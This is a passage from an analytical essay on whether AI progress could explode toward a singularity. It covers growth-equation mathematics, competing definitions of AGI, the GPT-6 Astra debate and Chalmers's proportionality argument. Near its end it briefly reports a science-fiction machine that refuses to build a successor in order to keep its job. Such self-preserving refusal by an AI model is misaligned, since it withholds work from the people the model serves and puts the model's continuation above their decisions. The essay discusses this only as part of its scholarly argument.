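The 2026 population figure comes from StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections. The earlier figures are estimates based on the years in which the population passed each billion, as listed by FindEasy and, for the eighth billion, by DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. Von Foerster's team gave the date a margin of error of 5.5 years, but the prediction still fails because the population is now growing by only 0.83% a year.

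World population kept up with the equation for decades. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the equation in 1994, about halfway to the supposed doomsday. Sandberg, however, says that the data stopped fitting in 1970. The dates when population reached each successive billion show how both can be true. From 1960 to 1974 population grew by about 2.1% a year, against 1.7% in the equation. From 1974 to 1987 it grew by 1.7%, against 2.1%. The growth rate fell behind the equation's in the 1970s, but population had built up such a lead that the total didn't fall behind for another two decades.

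*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the Doomsday model's failure to its lack of any limit on resources. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a limiting term and gets a reasonable fit, but a good fit doesn't identify the limit. Falling birth rates are a better explanation than scarcity. The original argument assumed that a more capable society would keep using its capability to increase its population. Sandberg reports Francis Heylighen's suggestion that people instead began having fewer children and investing more in each. United Nations (2024) projections show the population peaking at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and birth rates in some countries are lower than forecasters had expected. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the peak at 10.6 billion in 2092.

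People couldn't have reproduced fast enough to follow the equation to the end, even if they had wanted to. If a quarter of the population were women of childbearing age, each had a child every year, and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. The equation's growth rate passes 25% around the end of 2022, almost four years before the predicted population reaches infinity. Sandberg mentions a revised model by Sergey Kapitza that removes the infinity by accounting for the finite speed of human reproduction.

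The historical data also didn't single out 2026. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a doomsday around 2100 fits reasonably well too, with a slightly different exponent. Sandberg describes another formula, based on five data points, in which each gap between fundamental shifts in human thinking is a quarter as long as the last and the dates converge on 2053. He also reports that Robin Hanson fitted two million years of world output better with a few successive exponentials than with a hyperbola, the kind of curve that von Foerster's team used. Growth has sped up over history, but that alone is poor evidence that it was ever heading for infinity.

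### Progress in steps

AI could get further along such a curve than people did, because developers can copy a trained system without waiting years for it to grow up as a person must. Improving the system still takes time. The growth equation leaves out this delay, so every gain in A speeds up progress immediately.

Ord instead treats progress as a series of loops in which AI helps build better AI, and he calls the time each loop takes the generation time. He compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap, though the howl seems to grow smoothly. For AI, each step may take months or years.

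Suppose that A starts at 1 and that each loop adds A² to it. The sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. At one loop a year, the continuous version of this growth, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after exactly one year, when the step-by-step version has reached only 2. The step-by-step version eventually outgrows every exponential, but it never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of loops can occur before any date and each loop adds a finite amount.

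The example also shows why a shrinking doubling time doesn't imply that progress reaches infinity in a finite time. In the fifth loop, A grows 1,807-fold in a year, which is nearly 11 doublings, or one every 34 days. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero, while the generation time stays at one year.

To reach infinity, a process has to complete infinitely many loops in a finite time. Ord proves that this happens if and only if two conditions hold:

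- The generation times add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about completing infinitely many ever-shorter stages.
- The gains add up to an infinite total, even if the individual gains get smaller.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for narrowly failing the other. If the nth loop takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, the process completes about 270 million loops in 20 years, and A is still finite. If the nth loop instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, the loop times have a finite total, and A reaches infinity after a little over 100 years.

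In the continuous equations, growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity is a narrow special case. Ord concludes that it becomes the default once loops take time. His mathematics is sound, so the remaining question is whether generation times could approach zero. A laboratory runs many loops at once, some of them very short. An AI can rewrite its scaffold (the software that surrounds the model and organises its work) in seconds, but designing better training methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. Ord expects the fast loops to run out of improvements quickly if the slow ones stand still. He supports this with rough magnitudes rather than measurements, but the opposite view would require every essential stage to become almost instantaneous, which seems very unlikely.

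### Solomonoff's model with a speed limit

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) built one of the earliest mathematical models of this feedback. He observed that the cost of computing was halving every four years. He argued that once artificial research capacity equaled that of human computer scientists, the cost would halve in two years, and faster still as the artificial share grew.

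When his model reaches infinity depends on spending. If a year's budget at the starting prices buys artificial capacity equal to that of the whole human computer science community, the model reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Solving his equation again gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices make up for most of the cut.

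Ord gives a simpler version of the model. AI researchers run on the computers that they are improving, so every doubling of computer speed doubles the speed of research, which halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that half a year. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

and at the end of year 4 speed is infinite.

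Suppose, unlike Ord, that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months in total. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but it now takes a month, as does every later one. At month 48, when speed would have become infinite without the limit, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. By the end of year 5, they have completed 13 one-month doublings, or 18 doublings in all, and are 262,144 times as fast as at the start. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, they would be less than six times as fast by then.

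| Shortest possible doubling | Full doublings in five years | Total improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | Infinitely many by year 4 | Infinite |
| One week | 60 | About 10^18 |
| One month | 18 | 262,144 |
| Six months | 6 | 64 |

Any lower limit on the doubling time removes the infinity, but limits of a week and six months lead to results that differ by a factor of more than 10^16. For anyone trying to anticipate the change, the length of the shortest doubling matters far more than whether the idealised curve has a singularity.

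The model also assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of research as the last. Ord points out that chip progress has needed more and more researchers and capital. If each doubling took more work than the one before, the doubling times would shrink more slowly, or might not shrink at all.

### Infinity on one scale and 100% on another

A quantity can also go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening, because of the measure people choose. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure. Suppose a system fails on 10% of its tasks, and its developers cut the failure rate by 2 percentage points a year.

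| Year | Reliability | Average number of tasks per failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | Infinite |

The last column is an invented illustration of Ord's point. It follows the growth equation exactly, with p = 2 and k = 0.02, so the formula for t* gives 1/(0.02 × 10) = 5 years. In year 5, the system stops making mistakes on one kind of task, and nothing else happens.

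Physicists would call this a coordinate singularity, one that disappears when they describe the same thing with different quantities. Physicists long thought the mathematics of a black hole broke down at its event horizon, until they found that the problem came only from their choice of coordinates. Changing coordinates did not remove the singularity at the centre.

Ord warns that the time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI, is somewhat like the time between failures. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task that METR tests, but it might still be bad at learning from few examples or at having original ideas.

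Not every change of scale removes an infinity. If A goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. But taking logarithms can change whether progress seems to be speeding up. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard rating. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of winning. Claims that AI progress is accelerating therefore depend more on the choice of scale than claims that it will become infinite do.

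To remove an infinity, a measure has to compress the whole endless range into a finite one, as reliability does. Such a measure always exists, so finding one isn't enough to dismiss the infinity. If a quantity A starts above 1 and grows without limit, for example, 1 − 1/A rises towards 1 and stays finite. The choice of measure has to depend on which quantity has consequences in the world. Someone deciding whether to leave a system unattended for a year may care more about the time between failures than about a rise in reliability from 99.99% to 99.999%.

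### Where the model stops applying

Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and that infinity was "a bit high" in his own case. He still thought a hundredfold increase in the scientific community within 11 years was very likely, and compared the effect to fitting a century of inventions into one year. Sandberg compares such growth models to theories of gravity, which also contain singularities. Physicists continue to use those theories and treat a singularity as the point where the theory no longer applies.

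Sandberg describes a paper in which economists called a growth curve plausible only if knowledge neither becomes infinite at a future date nor falls to zero at a past one. An exponent p above 1 fails the first condition and one below 1 fails the second, which leaves only p = 1, exponential growth. Sandberg rightly objects that a simple model doesn't need to hold for all time, a standard the exponential should fail too.

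A model in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time may still be useful over a huge range of capability and a very short time. In the first table's example with p = 2, A rises from 1 to 20 in 1.9 years and then from 20 to 20,000 in about five weeks. If the model broke down only at 20,000, it would have correctly predicted a 20,000-fold rise.

A model of AI progress could also break down early. The population equation failed in the 1970s, little more than a decade after it was published and about half a century before the date when it predicted an infinite population. The equation couldn't be used to predict when it would fail, so people who defend a model of AI progress by saying that it only has to hold for a while need separate evidence about how long it will hold.

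Ord suggests how an intelligence explosion might unfold as it runs into limits, assuming that each generation of AI improves on the last by about the same percentage. At first, human researchers drive exponential progress at roughly today's pace. As AI takes over more of the research, generation times shrink and the growth rate rises, so progress is faster than exponential. Once generation times can't shrink any further, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

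Solomonoff's model with the one-month limit covers the middle of this sequence. Growth is faster than exponential for 46.5 months and exponential after that. If something capped the total improvement at a millionfold, or about 20 doublings, the model would reach the cap in month 62. Real growth would probably start slowing before then.

It is uncertain how capable AI could become. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. But growth could stop long before AI reached the limits of reasoning, because silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data could not support further improvement. Two intelligence explosions might therefore end at very different levels of capability.

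These points don't mean the change would be gentle. Ord points out that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times as fast and the curve of progress kept its shape, because each year would then bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

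## Is there a moment at which AI becomes human-level?

A forecast of what follows human-level AI needs a starting date, and there may not be one. AI surpasses people at different tasks in different years. Pocket calculators were better than anyone at arithmetic by the 1970s, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. By 2026 AI could solve research-level problems in mathematics, but, as LeCun pointed out to Musk, no car could drive itself in all conditions.

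If we listed every cognitive task that people do, with the year in which AI first does each one as well as a person, the earliest year would be decades in the past. The latest may be decades away, because one hard task is enough to delay it. AI will pass the halfway point of the list somewhere in between, but nothing special happens then, and the date depends on how finely we divide the tasks.

Each entry also depends on what "as well as a person" means. AI could match a typical translator years before it matches the best one, and it could do either at a hundred times the cost. Reliability can shift the date too. Suppose a job has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time and one that gets it right 99% of the time would both look nearly human when judged on single steps, but the first would finish the job only 36% of the time (0.95^20) and the second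 82%.

In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Musser separates how general a system is from how good it is. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. These researchers could agree on what a model can do and still give dates for AGI that are years apart.

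### What three definitions require

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in place of a single threshold. An "emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks, which include learning new skills but exclude physical work. A "competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. They rated the chatbots of 2023 as emerging, and thought "competent" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

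*How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) builds on their work with its own three-level scale, whose top level is an AI that can "fully self-evolve without any human intervention". If the word AGI is reserved for that level, then AGI can improve itself by definition.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future, asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which the world reaches when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation is feasible rather than whether anyone has adopted it. This is a very high standard, since machines that did every task better than people would still not meet it if they cost more than human workers for even one task, such as plumbing.

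The forecasting site Metaculus uses concrete tests instead. Its question about the first "weakly general AI" requires one system to do four things, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises:

- pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince judges that it is human
- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test that requires knowledge about the world
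- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The tests for the "first general AI system" only have to be possible for "at least some humans". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same criteria, which begin with a two-hour Turing test in which the judges actively try to expose the machine and can send it images and audio. The other tests cover knowledge of many academic fields, programming and assembling a model car from written instructions. According to the criteria as Our World in Data (2023) reproduced them, a typical college-educated person should find all of this easy.

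| | Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | First general AI system (Metaculus) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human standard | Median skilled adult | Human workers at every task | Typical college-educated person | At least some people |
| Breadth | Wide range of cognitive tasks | Every task | Four tests | Four tests |
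| Must one system do it all? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must it be cheaper than people? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Physical work | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A copy of Metaculus's question list from July 2026 gave August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system, a little over four years later. The gap between the two definitions is only a rough measure of the effect of wording, because the same forecasters did not necessarily answer both questions. Manifold, where people bet play money, has shown an expected date of 2036 for the harder criteria, but that is a mean, which a few very late guesses can pull well past the median.

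The rule that one system must pass every test also affects the date. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted three of the four weakly general tests as passed, leaving only the video game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited three different models, which OpenAI released over about five years: GPT-3 for the Winograd test, GPT-4 for the SAT and GPT-4.5 for the Turing test. If Mollick was right, the official date of weakly general AI may depend on when somebody gets round to testing one model on all four tests, including a game that has little to do with the model's effect on the world.

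### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but that it had come in bits and pieces. Earlier that year, he had told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected AGI to still be "jagged" but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

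OpenAI's charter sets a different test, defining AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The launch of GPT-6 Astra gave little evidence on whether the model meets this test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch also left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work.

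Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, institutions and regulation. The charter's threshold could therefore move. If AI makes a kind of work very cheap, that work may shrink as a share of the economy, and "most economically valuable work" will increasingly mean the work AI still does badly. AI could then transform the economy several times without ever meeting the definition.

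ARC Prize, the organisation behind one of the tests that Brockman cited, did not call Astra AGI. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that managed its memory, and in the better set-up it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most situations in life lack.

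ARC Prize's caution follows from its definition of AGI, which requires a system to be able to acquire any skill a human can. A system that can't learn the games doesn't meet this definition. Success would show only that the system can acquire one kind of skill, and no finite set of tests could confirm that it can acquire them all. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI. He was also confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

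"As efficiently as a human" is ambiguous too, because efficiency can be measured in experience or in money. Astra learnt the games in fewer moves than people did, but it was much less efficient in money. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The same money would have bought roughly 1,470 human attempts, far more than the number of games in the test.

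The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, found Astra impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he called the robustness of its abilities the key question, and nobody yet knew the answer. He suspected that it would do best on tasks where a computer can check the answers, and that it would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He called the whole assessment "VERY tentative". Three days later Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted that "AGI has arrived", and Marcus replied that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Huang had already made the claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could build a company worth a billion dollars. Fortune reported that Huang pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company had to stay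 that valuable.

Marcus also made a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024 about whether AI could do ten tasks, ranging from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. The Physics Forums user gleem reposted the list in *On Progress Toward AGI*. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had managed any of the tasks by the time of Astra's release. Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of them look more like tests of superintelligence, and accuses independent experts of moving the goalposts.

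Forrester is right about the Nobel Prize. Few people could make such a discovery, and probably no one could do all ten tasks. The film is a fairer test, since ordinary adults follow films all the time. The list is a good record of what AI can't yet do, but a poor threshold for human-level AI.

Forrester calls Astra AGI, using criteria it published in August 2025: learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It rates Astra as "competent", the lowest of its four stages, which still requires close supervision, and concedes that Astra loses whatever it learns in a session when the session ends. Writing the criteria down in advance kept Forrester from changing them to fit the result, but criteria set in advance can still be too easy to meet.

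Further testing could settle part of this dispute, such as whether Marcus is right about robustness or whether Astra can learn skills quite unlike ARC Prize's games, but not whether a supervised system that forgets what it has learned should be called AGI. Shortly before the launch, Altman told an interviewer that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term" and that people at OpenAI talked more about a "continuous ramp", according to Information Age.

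### Does the vagueness matter?

Many useful words are vague. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. "Human-level AI" might be vague in the same way. The AI of 1990 was clearly below human level, and an AI that did everything better than any human would clearly be above it, even if nobody could name the day AI reached human level.

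This is a good defence of the concept, but a forecast about what comes "after human-level AI" also needs a starting point to measure time from. The choice of starting point hardly matters if the period when it is unclear whether AI is human-level is short compared with what follows, but if most of the acceleration happens during that period, the forecast depends on which one is chosen.

Two invented cases show the difference. In both, research is still at its old pace on the earliest date when anyone could reasonably call AI human-level. The pace then rises exponentially within each period until research is ten times as fast. "Years of progress" are the years the same work would have taken at the old pace.

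| | Short vague period | Long vague period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earliest reasonable date for human-level AI | Start of 2030 | Start of 2028 |
| Latest reasonable date | Start of 2031 | Start of 2034 |
| Pace of research at the latest date | 1.2 times the old pace | 8 times the old pace |
| Date when research is ten times as fast | Start of 2041 | Start of 2035 |
| Years of progress inside the vague period | 1.1 | 20.2 |
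| Years of progress afterwards, up to tenfold | 41.5 | 9.0 |
| Share of that progress inside the vague period | 3% | 69% |

In the first case, tenfold research comes ten or eleven years after human-level AI. People who disagree about the definition will still agree that the change took about a decade, so the comparison with baldness holds. In the second case, the gap is either one year or seven. Two people who agree on all the events will still disagree about whether research exploded within a year of human-level AI or sped up over seven years, and no further measurement could show which of them is right.

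The available estimates suggest that the vague period could last several years. The two Metaculus dates are about four years apart, and Legg expects three to six years between his minimal and full AGI, according to The Decoder. Even a six-year vague period would matter little if the acceleration took fifty years, but it would matter if the acceleration took only two.

How much of the acceleration falls inside the vague period depends on which skills AI acquires first. AI is already strong at programming and mathematics, which AI research needs, and much weaker at physical work, which it needs less. This makes it more likely that much of the acceleration will fall inside the period, because research could speed up enormously before any machine assembled a model car. But if research also depends on something that AI learns late, such as choosing which problems are worth working on, people would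 still limit its pace, and most of the acceleration would come at the end of the period or later.

A forecaster can avoid much of the problem by counting from a more specific event. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development could start from the date when AI can do most of an AI researcher's work at a stated cost and reliability. That threshold is still somewhat vague, but it doesn't depend on *Montezuma's Revenge* or on a definition of AGI.

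## Does superintelligence follow soon after human-level AI?

People argue about when AI will reach human level mostly because of what they expect to follow. The classic argument that superintelligence will follow comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly occur.

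Good's best-known version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

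Good's argument begins with a machine that already far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. In today's terms that machine is a superintelligence, so the argument doesn't cover how people would get there from human-level AI. Good discusses that step in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that nobody needed a machine with a man's intelligence because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that one costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent.

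He gave no calculation for the doubling. In another early essay, quoted by Open Philanthropy (2016), he supposed that people could build a machine as intelligent as a small lizard, then one as intelligent as a baby for many times the cost, and then "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. Presumably he meant that Newton's brain was not much bigger than anyone else's, so a machine with a genius's intelligence should cost little more than one with an ordinary person's. That is a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but not to go far past Newton.

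### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided the route to superintelligence into three premises:

- There will be human-level AI before long.
- If there is human-level AI, there will be greater-than-human AI soon after.
- If there is greater-than-human AI, there will be superintelligence soon after.

He defines human-level AI as AI at least as intelligent as an average person, and greater-than-human AI as AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

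Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the two later steps, but he chose the slower version because it was harder to reject. If each of those steps took thirty years, superintelligence would come sixty years after human-level AI, which many people would call a slow takeoff, and his argument would still be correct.

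Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers didn't count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be little more than that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

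His conclusion contains three claims, though people often treat it as one: that superintelligence is possible, that someone will build it, and that it will come quickly. Someone could accept the first without accepting either of the others, and each needs different support.

### Is superintelligence possible?

Chalmers's main argument for human-level AI is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, by simulating its inner processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that human minds can do things no computer can. Chalmers answers that an AI doesn't have to be an ordinary computer and could use whatever physical process gives the brain its advantage. The philosopher John Searle argued that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers answers that a system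 with superintelligent behaviour would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

Chalmers also argued that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people who can plan ahead should be able to produce it much faster. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* later published 26 responses to his paper. In one of them, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that our own existence is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because even if it evolves almost nowhere in the universe, anyone who asks the question must live in a place where it did. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role because of this objection.

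Neither argument supports more than human-level AI. Chalmers argues that AI could go further because it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. Selmer Bringsjord, another philosopher in the symposium, objected that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers replied that superintelligence doesn't require a more powerful class, since mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same one.

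In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter considered whether intelligence might have an upper bound. Such a bound would rule out what he calls an intelligence singularity, which is infinite intelligence in finite time. It would rule out superintelligence only if the bound were close to the human level.

Three other contributors, Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn, thought AI would lack something essential to human intelligence, such as understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that developers could give an AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems. This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is impossible, but this approach may delay superintelligence, because a robot that learns by handling objects can't learn much faster than the objects move.

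The AI researcher Drew McDermott was ready to accept AI somewhat beyond the human level, but in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012) he saw little reason to believe in AI far beyond it. Chalmers asked him to imagine a being that could achieve in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Chalmers thought such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so hundreds of minds no better than the best human ones could match this feat if they ran 158 million times as fast. The possibility of superintelligence is the best supported of the three claims because it doesn't depend on any mind being cleverer than the cleverest person.

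### Will anyone build it?

Chalmers expects human-level AI to lead to AI that surpasses humans because developers will probably build it by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

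This step looks stronger now than in 2010, because developers used machine learning to build the systems that people now argue about calling AGI. Igor Aleksander objected in the symposium that nobody could design a greater-than-human system without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of the mind. Without either, developers have since trained models that beat most people at mathematics.

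Chalmers's argument from there to superintelligence relies on his proportionality thesis, that any gain in intelligence brings at least as large a percentage gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people score 100 on some scale and that the best system they can design scores 110. That system is 10% more intelligent than people, so by the thesis it can design a system at least 10% better than the one people designed, with a score of at least 121. The next would score at least 133, and so on.

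Proportionality isn't enough by itself. If the best system people could design scored 90, that system could design one that scored at most 81, and the next would score at most 73. The argument also requires that people already be at what Chalmers calls a takeoff point, where they can build something more intelligent than themselves.

The thesis could also fail gradually. Chalmers suggests, as an example, that superintelligence might require 100 times human intelligence. The hypothetical cases below start at the human level, set to 1, and assume a 10% gain in the first generation.

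| Gains in later generations | Level after 10 generations | Level after 49 generations | Generations needed to reach 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 107 | 49 |
| 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, 2% … (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.33 | 1.55 | About 6 × 10^19 |
| 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … (half the previous gain) | 1.21 | 1.21 | Never reached |

If each gain is half the previous one, AI never becomes more than about 21% more intelligent than people. If the gains shrink more slowly, as in the middle row, intelligence rises without limit, but too slowly for anyone to be alive when it reaches superintelligence, even if each generation takes a second.

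McDermott argued that exponentially shrinking improvements approach a limit, as in the bottom row of the table. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each new generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. That answers the logical objection but leaves open whether such generations will keep appearing. Chalmers accepted that a full singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

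His own evidence for the thesis was brief. He thought a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that made the next increase much larger than 10%. As an example, he suggested that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) objects that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that returns will stay high through many generations. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

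Chalmers has a partial answer to both objections. The thesis only has to hold for one type of system and for enough generations. He also shows that the same argument works for capacities other than intelligence, such as programming, as long as having more of the capacity improves the ability to create systems with still more of it. Thorstad replies that Turing's machines may have had no design ability, which is fair, but an AI that can write code for its successor does have some. The top row of the table still requires 49 generations in a row without diminishing returns, though, and a single example from the 1940s is very weak evidence for that.

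A teacher in the audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a useful test of the argument's form. Suppose we could teach someone to be a "superteacher", better than every existing teacher. Because teachers also teach other teachers, a superteacher could produce even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this to happen. Chalmers thought it unclear that we could teach a superteacher at all, and suspected that the limits of the human brain would bring diminishing returns. Good's argument has the same form, so it can succeed only if designing AI differs from teaching people in some relevant way. The most plausible difference is that AI designers can replace the whole system, while a teacher has to work with the pupil's existing brain.

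Thorstad expects diminishing returns in AI as well. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so the easiest fish are caught first. Adjusted for inflation, drug companies got over forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that returns diminish because the remaining problems are harder, whoever works on them, so AI researchers would face the same decline. They would, but if each improvement also produces more or better researchers, research effort may grow fast enough to make up for it. Which effect is larger depends on quantities that can't be worked out from Thorstad's fishing analogy or Chalmers's Turing example.

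The economist Robin Hanson offered a longer historical record in *Fund UberTool?*. Tools often improve each other in cycles, and occasionally a group of tools improves very quickly this way. Hanson observed that such bursts usually run out soon, and that at most three in human history substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. This is a good reason to doubt any particular claim that a burst has begun, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI could change that rate again, because in every earlier burst the people using the tools stayed about as clever as before.

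An explosion in one capacity may not extend to others. Chalmers thought that an explosion in programming ability would extend to another ability only if the two were correlated, and he considered the extent of such correlations an open question. He found a correlation with the ability to do science more plausible than one with the capacity to be happy. An AI could therefore become vastly superhuman at writing software and still fall short of superintelligence as most authors define it.

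Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might decide not to build greater-than-human AI, or prevent others from building it. He discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, who generally agreed that the United States would not try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. An AI might also decide not to create a successor. Good mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good's solution was to let the machine improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

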